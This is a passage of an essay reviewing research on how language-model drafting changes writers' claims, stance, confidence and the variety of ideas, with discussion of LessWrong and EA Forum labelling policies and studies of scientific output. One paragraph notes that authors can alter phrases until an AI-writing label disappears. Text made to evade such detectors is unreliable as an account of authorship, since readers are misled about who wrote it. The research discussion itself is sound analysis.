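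Another moderator, Raemon, worried more about the site's culture. Anyone who posts a statement vouches that it is interesting and belongs in a larger conversation, whether or not they agree with it, but a model can fill a page with sentences that nobody has chosen for those reasons. Raemon thought that more than three quarters of LessWrong's users would be making a mistake to give models a significant role in their writing. The exceptions would be people who had written several highly rated posts or obviously could.

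The rules might also discourage useful work by models. One LessWrong user argued that anyone who gets a model to do good alignment research must then persuade people to read something with an AI label, and that the people best at getting such research from models may have no reputation to help them. A moderator answered that models could not yet do such research, or at least not so easily that checking the result and writing it up would be a burden for an expert. The moderator also thought it more than 80% likely that such research would come from the big AI companies first.

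Models have since supplied the main ideas for important results in mathematics, so the moderator's first answer no longer holds up well, at least for claims that people can check. The second answer has held up better. Khanna, Putterman and Song did more or less what the moderator recommended when they verified a model's algorithm and wrote it up themselves. This works while experts can verify research as fast as models produce it, but if models begin to produce sound alignment research faster than that, a rule that depends on experts' time will keep some of it from readers.

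### What the rules hide and what labels could show

Filtering can make the published share move in the opposite direction from the submitted share. Let *w* be the fraction of LessWrong's submissions that come from new users. At Ruby's rates for 2026, the flagged share of all submissions is

F = 0.74w + 0.06(1 − w).

If moderators reject every flagged post by a new user and publish everything else, the only flagged posts on the site will be by established users.

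| New users' part of submissions | Flagged share of submissions | Flagged share of published posts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 40% | 4.8% |
| 80% | 60% | 2.9% |

As more new users arrive, the flagged share of submissions more than doubles, but the flagged share of published posts falls by almost half because every accepted newcomer adds an unflagged post. Someone who counted only published posts would conclude that model writing was declining. The real flagged share of published posts is probably even lower, since LessWrong also rejects high-scoring posts by established users.

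LessWrong could avoid the problem by publishing monthly counts of submitted posts and posts flagged by Pangram, with separate figures for new and established users. Outsiders can already compile some of these figures because the site lists its rejected posts publicly.

The code of each labelled block includes the name of the model, so a simple program could count the words in these blocks and calculate the share of the site's published text that authors attribute to each model. This share is harder to get from a detector that scores whole posts. The count would miss some model-written text, since authors who expect readers to skip labelled blocks have a reason not to label it. It would also include some text that the author is only quoting, because moderators have told users to put quotations of suspected model text into blocks so that the automatic check doesn't reject the post. Running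 Pangram on the text outside the blocks would give some idea of how much model-written text is unlabelled.

The EA Forum's labels are closer to a usable time series. The forum publishes most posts that aren't spam, so the labelled fraction of published posts should be close to the fraction among submissions. Every post since 3 July 2026 has gone through the same process, regardless of what its author disclosed. Anyone could count the posts in each of the four bands every month and compare the votes they receive. This would also help answer a user's challenge from May to find the post with the most AI writing among those with more than 200 karma (the forum's score from readers' votes). Laing had said that he was yet to see a brilliant article written with AI in this way.

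The forum doesn't label comments or quick takes (short posts), so the labels cover the arguments people put forward but not most of the replies in which others correct them. Authors can also see the label on a draft before they publish it. Some will rewrite the model's paragraphs in their own words, and others will change phrases until the label disappears. Both would lower the labelled share, although only the first involves much thought. If the forum kept the score of each first draft, with authors' permission, it could at least measure how much text people alter before publication.

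The eight weeks between the two versions of the policy may be the most useful period to study. During that time authors described their own use of models while the moderators ran Pangram in the background, so the forum should have both an author's account and a score for some posts. Comparing them would show how often the accounts match the scores, and whether authors who admit to using a model differ from those who don't. The bands would also make it easy to pick authors of both "Mostly AI-written" and unlabelled posts to interview about whether they can defend what they posted.

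## Experiments on what model drafting does to a writer's claims and ideas

Evander H. took back a view that Claude had helped write. Researchers can study how often a model's draft departs from what its author thinks by comparing people who write with a model to people who write without one, or by having a model edit a text whose author has already settled on a claim.

### Essays on money and happiness

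In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 generated less than 40% of their essay with it. The other 27 relied on it heavily, and their essays were nearly 70% more likely to take neither side than those written without a model.

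Random assignment doesn't rule out selection bias in this comparison, because participants chose how heavily to use the model. People with no firm view may be readier to let a model write for them, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Suppose that 40% of the control group's essays were neutral. The figure for heavy users could then reach 67% because the model made their essays more neutral, or because more of them would have written neutral essays without it.

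| Neutral essays | If the model changed people's stance | If undecided people chose heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| Control group (45) | 40% | 40% |
| Heavy users (27) | 67% | 67% |
| Light users (28) | 39% | 14% |
| Everyone with a model (55) | 53% | 40% |

Only the last two rows differ, so the light users' essays matter as much as the heavy users'. Comparing all 55 with the control group would keep the benefit of random assignment, but with groups this small, a gap between 40% and 53% could easily be due to chance.

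A neutral essay may also reflect its author's actual opinion. The questionnaire before the task covered AI and writing habits but not money, so nobody can check this. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs. But the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays, so a writer's satisfaction is weak evidence of how much of the draft is their own.

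### Edits that change a claim

Some writers use a model only after they have made up their minds. To study this, Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021 for or against self-driving cars. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the same first drafts, with instructions that ranged from expanding the ideas to correcting the grammar.

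They compared the versions with text embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and texts with similar subjects and wording usually get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

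The students' own revisions moved their essays a short distance, in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and in much the same direction, into a region that contained none of the human essays. This happened even when the models were told only to revise for grammar, though the distance was then small. Measured with one embedding model, it was 0.010 to 0.013 without the expert's comments and about three times as large with them, and some of those comments asked for changes to claims and evidence. The paper's "minimal" instruction was to rewrite the essay at a similar length, so it didn't test light editing. Measured with a different embedding model, Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved the essays roughly five to nine times as far under this instruction as under the grammar one.

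Part of the common direction is probably tone. When making general revisions, the models used 40–60% fewer pronouns and at least 57% more adjectives, and embeddings reflect those changes as well as changes in claims. Embeddings can also fail to reflect a change in a claim. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion but dropped "perhaps", so the sentence stated the student's view more firmly while giving a reason against it. The two versions share most of their words, so their embeddings may well be close together.

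Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently change writers' conclusions, but they measured distance and wording, not how many claims a model reversed. Even a few reversals would still matter for a forum like LessWrong, whose rules exempt light editing from labelling, because a reader who found a reversed claim in an unlabelled post would reasonably blame the author.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured stance more directly. They built classifiers that score a post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) on topics such as abortion and feminism, and asked nine models to improve human-written posts while preserving the author's voice and meaning. Most of the models still shifted the average score, and models from different companies tended to shift it in similar directions. The classifiers rely on embeddings, so an enthusiastic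 tone could account for some of the shift.

The direction in which a model moved people's posts was only loosely related to the opinion it gave when the researchers asked, with a correlation of 0.41. The models were favourable to atheism when asked, for example, but tended to move people's posts against it. A model's stated opinion on AI risk is therefore not a reliable guide to how it would alter a post on the subject.

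Tsirtsis and colleagues also worked out what happens if people keep reading each other's edited posts. In a simple case of their model, everybody starts with the same opinion x₀, gives it a weight λ, and gives the rest of the weight to the posts they read. A language model moves each post a fraction 1 − *m* of the way towards some point ν. Opinion then settles at the value *x* that satisfies

x = λx₀ + (1 − λ)(mx + (1 − m)ν).

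Suppose the group's starting opinion, x₀, is 0.5 and the model moves posts a tenth of the way towards 1. The first round of posts is then at 0.55. If people give their starting opinion a weight of 0.2, the group settles at 0.64, a shift nearly three times as large as the one from the first edit. If they give it a weight of 0.5, the group settles at just under 0.55. People who have argued about AI risk for years may be closer to a weight of 0.5, and newcomers closer to 0.2.

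### Neutral essays and confident paragraphs

Abdulhai's heavy users sounded more neutral, but in a much larger experiment, models made writers seem more opinionated. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,501 British adults for the main study in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. Each person rated their agreement with three political propositions, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph about each one. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another paragraph from one of these, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion. Readers who didn't know a model was involved judged the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident.

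The studies' results probably differ because Röttger's models received the writer's position and could strengthen it, whereas people writing about money could give the model the essay question without stating a view. The choice of model may matter too. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested how newer models give advice. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra mostly amplified the user's stated lean, while Grok 4.6 often overrode it. Claude Sonnet 5 reached no conclusion in 89% of its answers to hypothetical versions of the questions. If models draft the way they advise, a forum's posts could become blander or more strident depending on which model its members use.

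The effect on confidence seems the most harmful to debates about AI risk. Using a model raised apparent confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs sounded unsure (the 10th percentile), but by only 2.6 points for those who already sounded sure (the 90th percentile). Readers weigh a forecast partly by how sure its author sounds, so narrowing this gap makes it harder for them to tell a careful judgment from a guess.

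Asking writers to check the draft did little to prevent this. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly in small ways, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, often saying that it reflected their opinion better. In a follow-up, warning writers about the distortions changed neither how much they edited nor which version they preferred. These results give some support to the LessWrong moderator who doubted that people could be trusted to vouch for model text.

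Röttger and colleagues also tried to fix the problem in the model. Instructing it to preserve the writer's stance reduced the added extremity from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. They had more success when they generated several drafts and used models trained on readers' ratings to pick the one closest to the writer's position. This cut the added extremity to 3.4 points, but writers then preferred the AI paragraph in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. Writers like paragraphs that seem clearer and more confident, and those paragraphs also tend to seem more extreme.

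### What reviewers look for

The third study by Abdulhai and colleagues used reviews from the ICLR 2026 conference. Pangram had classed about a fifth of these reviews as fully AI-generated. The researchers selected some 9,000 papers that had both a fully human review and a fully AI-generated one, and used GPT-4o to pick out up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review. The table shows the approximate share of reviews that mention each point, calculated from their results.

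| Point | Human reviews | AI-generated reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17% | 12% |
| Lack of clarity, as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Relevance, as a strength | 10% | 7% |
| Novelty, as a strength | 17% | 16% |
| Poor generalization, as a weakness | 11% | 18% |
| Poor scalability, as a weakness | 3% | 7% |

The AI-generated reviews also gave higher scores. The gap is a full point in the paper's abstract but 0.3 in its results, where the averages are 4.43 and 4.13 on a scale from 0 to 10.

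Both reviews in each pair are of the same paper, so differences between papers can't explain these results. Differences between reviewers still could, because someone who has a model write a review may have less time or less interest in the subject. Some reviewers may also have used the model only to write up their own notes.

The drop in complaints about clarity is a concern for a field that depends on written argument. An unclear passage sometimes hides a missing step in the reasoning, and a human reviewer who gets stuck there will often say so. A model may supply a plausible reading without mentioning the problem, though the study doesn't test this explanation.

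### Whether writers come to believe the draft

A model could change what people publish without changing what they think. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* by asking 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, set to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally strong effect in the other direction.

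Afterwards, 45% of the people who had used the favourable assistant said in a survey that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effect was about 0.5 standard deviations (a measure of how much people vary) for the opinions in the posts and about 0.2 for those in the survey, so people's beliefs moved less than half as far as their writing did. Most people thought the suggestions were balanced, including more than half of those who probably disagreed with them.

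Newer research finds a similar pattern on more serious topics. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a March 2026 study that covered the death penalty, standardized testing and voting by felons. In PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, co-author Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University says the researchers did the study partly because so many places, including Gmail, Google Docs and social media, already offer such suggestions. Scientific American reports that attitudes moved towards the AI's position even among people who used none of its text.

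That last result is a problem for any measure of the model-written share, which would count those people's writing as entirely human. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Reactive Writers*. They interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of them writing with an opinionated GPT-3 assistant, and analysed 1,291 other sessions. Suggestions appeared whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, which is often when people are working out what to say next. Writers began to ask themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, rather than what they thought. Some who rejected a suggestion wrote a rebuttal to it, so it still determined their topic.

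Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of covering it in their essay, and 1.65 times the odds of covering it in the text they typed themselves. These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued what people had already written and so tended to suggest topics they had in mind. But people with the favourable assistant also wrote about different topics from those with the critical one, which is harder to explain in that way.

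Writers in the interviews felt in control because they could always reject or change a suggestion, and they did keep that part of their epistemic agency. But they had much less control over which ideas they considered, and this was hard to notice because they made each decision to accept or reject a suggestion themselves.

The researchers had set up all of these assistants to argue for one side. An ordinary assistant has weaker leanings and would presumably change users' beliefs less, but its leanings are undisclosed and roughly the same for every user of the model.

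### Variety across writers

A model can improve each person's text and still leave a group with fewer ideas. Kosch and colleagues summarise the best-known experiment, in which Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that story writers with access to a model's ideas wrote stories that were better but more alike. Anderson and colleagues found much the same in brainstorming, where people who used a model felt more productive but their ideas converged as a group.

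Jiang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Artificial Hivemind* that using several companies' models wouldn't solve this, because the models resemble each other. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Across a wider set of open-ended prompts, 61% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had a cosine similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.

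Whether 0.8 is high depends on how different ideas would score. In a simplified embedding with only two numbers, the first might measure how much a text is a metaphor about time, and the second might be positive for rivers and negative for thieves. A river metaphor at (3, 1) and a thief metaphor at (3, −1) would then have a cosine of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. They score highly because they answer the same prompt, even though they express different ideas about time.

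Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that real embeddings behave similarly. Jiang and colleagues had compared their results with pairs of answers to different prompts, which typically score about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that gave different ideas to the same prompt. These typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues were testing exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

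Labelling the ideas gives a clearer picture than measuring cosine similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 read 750 answers from 15 newer models and record what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. In the answers they re-examined from the original study, a river appeared in 90% and weaving in 3%. There was one dominant idea and many rare ones, not two clusters.

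Nobody knows whether people would do better. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that keeps doing so may just be imitating them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected models had written most of the submissions.

They also tested whether a different prompt restores variety. Telling the models to act as a poet known for startling images increased the number of directions in which the answers' vectors varied, by one measure from 44 to 120. Among answers that Claude could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and this rise could be due to chance. The prompt clearly made the wording more varied, but it may not have produced many more ideas.

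Texts can also become more alike in wording while keeping their content. Kosch and colleagues cite Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that models made the style more uniform but left the core content the same. A study of safety posts would therefore have to count distinct arguments as well as compare embeddings. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a study that took a similar approach to 2,200 college admissions essays and found that each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. The study compared people with a model working alone, so it roughly represents the extreme case in which every applicant hands over the whole task.

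### How far this applies to safety researchers

Most people in these experiments were members of the public doing a short paid task. Abdulhai's participants earned $8 for an essay about money that they would never have to defend. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people with more at stake may check a draft more carefully, but their main results held when they excluded cases in which writers reported little knowledge of an issue, little confidence or little interest in it, so indifference can't fully explain the results. In Jakesch's experiment, people who probably disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, which is some reason to expect smaller effects on researchers with settled views.

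Most of the models tested were small or old. A current frontier model is much less likely than Claude Haiku to reverse a sentence's meaning while correcting its grammar. Slant may be more persistent, since Tsirtsis and colleagues included the recent GPT-5.6 Luna in their tests. *Advising or Convincing?* also found that current models still pull advice towards their own opinions, most strongly on moral questions, which are the subject of much of the debate about AI risk.

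Experiments that have a model rewrite every text also exaggerate what happens in practice. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) had a model rewrite research abstracts to see whether traces of the writers' native languages survived. The rewriting weakened these traces more than they had weakened in ordinary abstracts after models came into use. The paper treats its result as an upper bound, because many researchers use a model on only part of an abstract or not at all.

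The ICLR reviews are the only evidence here from experts doing their normal work, but that study did not assign reviewers to use a model. A better test for the safety debate would have forecasters privately record a probability, then write a rationale with or without a current model. Readers would guess the probability from the text. If their guesses were further off for the model-drafted rationales, model drafting would be making it harder to tell what the forecasters thought, whatever share of the words the model had written.

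The effects varied with how people used the model, and until someone runs such a test, that variation may be the most useful guide for careful writers. In Abdulhai's first study, people who consulted the model but wrote most of the essay themselves produced work much like the control group's. In Röttger's, distortion averaged 10 to 11 points across the rated qualities when the model started from a rating or a list of reasons, but 5 to 6 when it started from a full paragraph. Neel Nanda's dictated posts are closest to the full-paragraph case, so readers probably get a fairly good idea of what he thinks, but may think he is somewhat surer of it than he is.

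## Observational studies of the range of topics a field explores

In several experiments, people who wrote with a model produced less varied work. But those people spent minutes on a question someone else had set, whereas researchers choose topics over years and consider funding, data and what their colleagues are doing. Observational studies of those choices use publication records to identify papers or authors that use AI and measure how widely their topics range. Because authors decide for themselves whether to use AI, these studies can show that AI use is associated with a wider or narrower range of topics, but not that it causes the difference.

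### AI as a research method

The best-known evidence of narrowing is in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), published in its final form in *Nature* in 2026. They took 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences and trained a classifier to recognise, from titles and abstracts, which ones had used AI in the research. It identified 310,957, or 0.75%. Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations.

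To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used an embedding model to place each paper at a point in a space with 768 dimensions. For a sample of papers at positions *pᵢ*, with average position *c*, the "knowledge extent" is the distance from the average to the farthest paper:

KE = max |pᵢ − c|.

The study compared 1,000 AI papers with 1,000 other papers from the same discipline, and repeated this with 1,000 different samples. The median extent of topics covered was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of their subfields.

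According to the paper's abstract, AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study. The evidence supports a weaker claim, because the paper compares AI papers with other papers rather than science with AI to science without it. Adding AI papers to a field can't remove a topic from it, so the field narrows only if scientists give up other topics to write those papers.

Samples of equal size can also become narrower while a field's total coverage grows. Suppose a forum published 100 posts in 2024, five on each of 20 topics. In 2026 it publishes 300 posts: 285 on ten popular topics, and 15 on a different topic each. The forum now covers 25 topics, but a reader who opens 100 posts at random will find only about 15. Hao and colleagues' measure is closer to what this reader sees than to the forum's total coverage.

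The measure also depends heavily on one paper in each sample, the one farthest from the average. If four papers sit at 0, 1, 2 and 9 on a line, their average is 3 and the extent is 6. Without the last paper, the extent is 1. Repeated sampling reduces the role of luck. The AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, which reflects how evenly papers spread over the space. So the concentration is probably real, though modest.

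A larger difference appeared in how often later papers cited each other. Hao and colleagues looked at papers that cited the same study and measured the fraction of pairs in which one paper cited the other. This fraction was 22% lower when the original study used AI. Many authors were responding to the same well-known paper without responding to each other, which would be a bad sign in a field that relies on argument. However, the papers citing a study that used AI covered a slightly wider range of topics than those citing other studies, so a single paper that uses AI doesn't seem to narrow the work that follows it.

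Hao and colleagues' best explanation is that AI methods work where data are plentiful, so the researchers who use them crowd into the same areas. This explanation applies to AI as a research method, but not obviously to AI as a writing tool. They would count a paper that used a neural network to read X-rays as an AI paper even if its authors wrote every word, but not a paper on fossils that Claude drafted. Far more papers use AI for writing than as a research method. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of model use in the text of 77% of biomedical papers from 2025.

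Even for AI as a research method, the evidence is mixed. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers adopting AI scored higher on measures of novelty, though the result depended on how they used it. Higher novelty is compatible with a narrower range of topics, because many papers can each contribute something new to the same crowded area.

### Output and reading among authors who write with models

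Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, used word frequencies to flag abstracts probably written with a language model. They checked 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mostly social science). They treated an author as having adopted a model from the month of their first flagged abstract, and compared the author's output before and after with that of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts. Output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. Estimates for particular groups of authors ranged from 24% to 89%.

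If these figures are right, authors who use models will write a growing share of the literature, and the topics they prefer will take up more of it. But Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that the method would show a rise in output even if models had no effect. By definition, the month before an author's first flagged paper contains no flagged papers. A month with many papers is more likely to contain a flagged one, so authors tend to write few papers in the month before their first flagged one.

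Suppose an author averages μ papers a month and the detector flags each paper at random with probability *p*. Under a standard model of random counts (the Poisson distribution), expected output is μ(1 − *p*) in the month before the first flag and μ after it. Output therefore seems to rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*), a 25% increase if *p* is 0.2, although the author's underlying average hasn't changed.

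Renault and colleagues then repeated the analysis on arXiv papers with flags unrelated to model use. The table shows the average rise after the first flag, converted to percentages.

| Flagging rule | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| Detector, after ChatGPT's release | 43% |
| Abstract contains "data", "paper" or "find" | 45% |
| Random flags | 35% |
| Detector, before ChatGPT's release | 12% |

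In reply, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accepted the problem but argued that it explains only part of the rise. When they flagged papers at random at the same rate as the detector, output after the first flag was still 13–20% higher with the detector's flags than with the random ones. They also compared output in the first halves of 2022 and 2024, which avoids the unusual month, for authors whose papers the detector had flagged in 2023. Output rose by 17–25%, though this comparison has no control group. A third design, with future adopters among the controls, gave an increase of about 7%, which they consider a lower bound. Authors who use models probably write more, but the increase looks much smaller than most of the original estimates, and Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that models caused it.

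Kusumegi and colleagues' evidence on reading is less exposed to this problem. In February 2023 Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and they compared visits to arXiv from Bing and from Google before and after the change. Bing users began to open books at a 26% higher rate, along with slightly newer papers that had fewer citations. The reference lists of authors who adopted models changed in a similar way. This counts against the worry that models send everyone to the same famous papers, at least for those early systems. It doesn't show that people asked more varied questions, because an author can support a familiar argument with obscure references.

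### Authors who work in more fields

In July 2026, Zheng, Hong and colleagues published *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, a study of the publication histories of 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. They estimated the model-written fraction of each paper with the mixture method and averaged the results for each scientist over 2023–2025. They then compared scientists who averaged above 15% with those who averaged below 5%, matching them on field, career stage, type of country and recent output.

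Zheng and colleagues measured breadth in several ways. The simplest was the average number of fields in which an author published, which rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, or 15.6% above the earlier trend. Another takes account of how far apart the fields are. If *p_c* is the share of an author's papers in field *c*, and *d(c, k)* is the distance between fields *c* and *k*, based on how rarely the same papers cite both, then

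RS = Σ p_c p_k d(c, k),

summed over every ordered pair of fields. An author who divides their papers equally between two fields at a distance of 0.2 scores 0.1. If the distance is 0.8, the score is 0.4. The average rose from 0.176 to 0.199 over the same three years.

Heavy users of models already had wider interests than light users before 2023, and the gap then grew. Zheng and colleagues think that adventurous researchers were more likely to take up models and that using them may have reinforced this tendency. The reinforcement is uncertain, since the gap might have grown anyway if heavy users' interests were already widening.

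Individual authors can also each cover more topics while the group as a whole covers fewer. If four researchers each study a different topic and then all switch to the same two, each covers twice as many topics as before, but the group covers two instead of four. Zheng and colleagues found some evidence against such narrowing. In the major fields, papers became more evenly distributed over some 3,000 topics after 2022, and authors who left their main field went to a wider variety of other fields.

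This finding conflicts with Hao and colleagues' conclusion less than the two studies' summaries suggest. Hao and colleagues compare papers that used AI methods with papers that didn't, mostly from before ChatGPT. The other study follows authors and estimates how much of their text came from a model. AI methods may draw researchers towards data-rich problems while writing tools make it easier to enter an unfamiliar field. The distinction between AI methods and writing tools is becoming harder to maintain, because a current model can choose the analysis, run it and draft the paper.

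Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, found a less encouraging result in about two million papers from the same biomedical archive. Papers with higher model-writing scores cited a wider mix of fields, but this relationship weakened by more than half between 2022 and 2024. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, a high score mostly reflected a standardized style, while by 2024 it also reflected model use. This change in what the scores measure could by itself have weakened the relationship.

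*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measured how much papers differ in their words and technical terms. It found that science as a whole remained diverse but computer science papers were becoming more alike, which may be the most relevant result for AI safety. The paper attributes this convergence to the growth of deep learning and generative AI as subjects. Alignment researchers could converge in the same way even if none of them used AI to write, because they all study the latest models.

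Writing style also makes these studies harder to interpret. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found that model-assisted papers covered fewer topics each, and that their titles and abstracts were closer to the typical language of those topics. But the paper points out that conventional wording can describe an original result.

Zheng and colleagues also studied how coauthors divide their work, using 137,120 papers whose authors had listed their contributions. The average author reported 4.78 roles in 2022 and 4.56 in 2025, and coauthors' roles overlapped less. Heavy users' range of fields also depended less on having collaborators from those fields. Perhaps people now ask a model some of what they used to ask a colleague. A biologist who does this may explore more topics, but loses someone who could have objected to the plan. The changes are small, however, and contribution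 statements include only what authors choose to report.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Researchers could be exploring more widely now and still converge later. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose a feedback loop in which models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users, and then learn from what those users say next. Users treat the model as an independent source, although some of its output repeats their own opinions. They therefore count the same evidence repeatedly, and the group can become confident of something false.

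Their formal model has one language model and *N* − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same number. In each round everyone gets a new, imprecise measurement. Users also tell the model what they currently believe, and it tells them what it believes. The model gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the model's belief a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other party's belief as much as one's own. When confidence based on old evidence travels from the users to the model and back, it returns multiplied by

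(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this product is 0.9, the recounted evidence fades, and new measurements eventually bring everyone to the truth. If it is 1.1, evidence from the first round has about 117 times its original weight after 50 round trips. New measurements arrive at a steady rate and can't outweigh this growth, so the early errors become permanent. With 100 users, weights of just over 0.1 are enough to cause this.

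Lock-in therefore looks almost unavoidable for a model with millions of users, but only if λ₁ stays fixed as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. If the model simply averages its users, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ₂, so lock-in requires users to trust the model more than themselves. Some newcomers to the AI risk debate may well do that, but it's a much stronger condition. Under this result, any permanent error also counts as lock-in, even if a group settles on 10.1 when the truth is 10.

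Qiu and colleagues illustrated the loop by having GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, simulate 100 people. Each simulated person started with an opinion on a question from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that could see everyone's opinions. On all four questions, the group converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about people because the simulated people received no new facts and, since they were all the same model, might have drifted together without any authority.

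For evidence from real use, the researchers analyzed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that people had with GPT models through one website over about a year. They extracted concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips of the branches. Two concepts count as similar if a small branch contains both. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

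Over the year, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend bent downwards all three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. An analysis of the most active users found effects in the same direction on six measures of variety, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure wasn't one of them.

The most detailed criticism seems to come from Qiu and colleagues themselves, who say they don't know why the drops occurred and couldn't rule out every other cause. A new version of a chatbot differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. For instance, it may be better at certain tasks, and people may then use it more for those tasks. People's questions to a chatbot may also become less varied without their beliefs doing so. Qiu and colleagues suggest a randomized test in which a browser extension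 alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

The formal model is most useful for showing where a feedback loop would do harm. Measurements that don't pass through a language model, and that people weigh heavily, keep a group's beliefs close to the facts. An alignment experiment can supply such a measurement, but a forecast about AI in 2035 can't be checked for years. Qiu and colleagues also mention a loop within science, in which authors and reviewers both rely on language models and so reinforce the models' preferences.

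### Newcomers and second-language writers

Models could also widen a debate by helping people take part who would otherwise have stayed out. In Kusumegi and colleagues' 2025 study, output rose most among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, by an estimated 43% on arXiv and 89% on bioRxiv and SSRN. The estimates for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries ranged from 24% to 46%.

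Renault and colleagues' criticism affects this contrast too, because the false rise grows with the flagging rate. If the detector flags 30% of one group's papers and 10% of another's, the apparent increases are 43% and 11% even if models have no effect on either group. People writing in a second language seem to use models more, so this error could explain some of the difference. Zheng and colleagues found separate support for the contrast by comparing each paper's references with those in its author's recent work. The references shifted most for authors from low- and middle-income countries where English isn't widely used, and that shift grew after 2022, probably mainly because of authors in China.

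*Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (Contaldi, 2026) counted author names instead of using detectors. Mathematics submissions to arXiv roughly doubled between September 2025 and September 2026, and two-thirds of the growth came from more distinct authors rather than more papers per author. Some of these authors may not be newcomers, since a mathematician who now writes two papers a year instead of one is more likely to appear in any given September. Still, the pattern doesn't fit a few people flooding the archive.

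New authors add to a debate only if people read them. Kusumegi and colleagues found that, among papers with no sign of model use, those with more complex writing were more likely to reach a journal or conference. Among model-assisted papers, those with more complex writing were less likely to. Readers who can no longer judge unknown authors by their prose may rely instead on names and institutions they recognise, which would exclude the people models had helped. LessWrong already has a version of this problem, since its detector classifies most new users' posts in 2026 as model-written and the site rejects them.

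### What a study of alignment research would need

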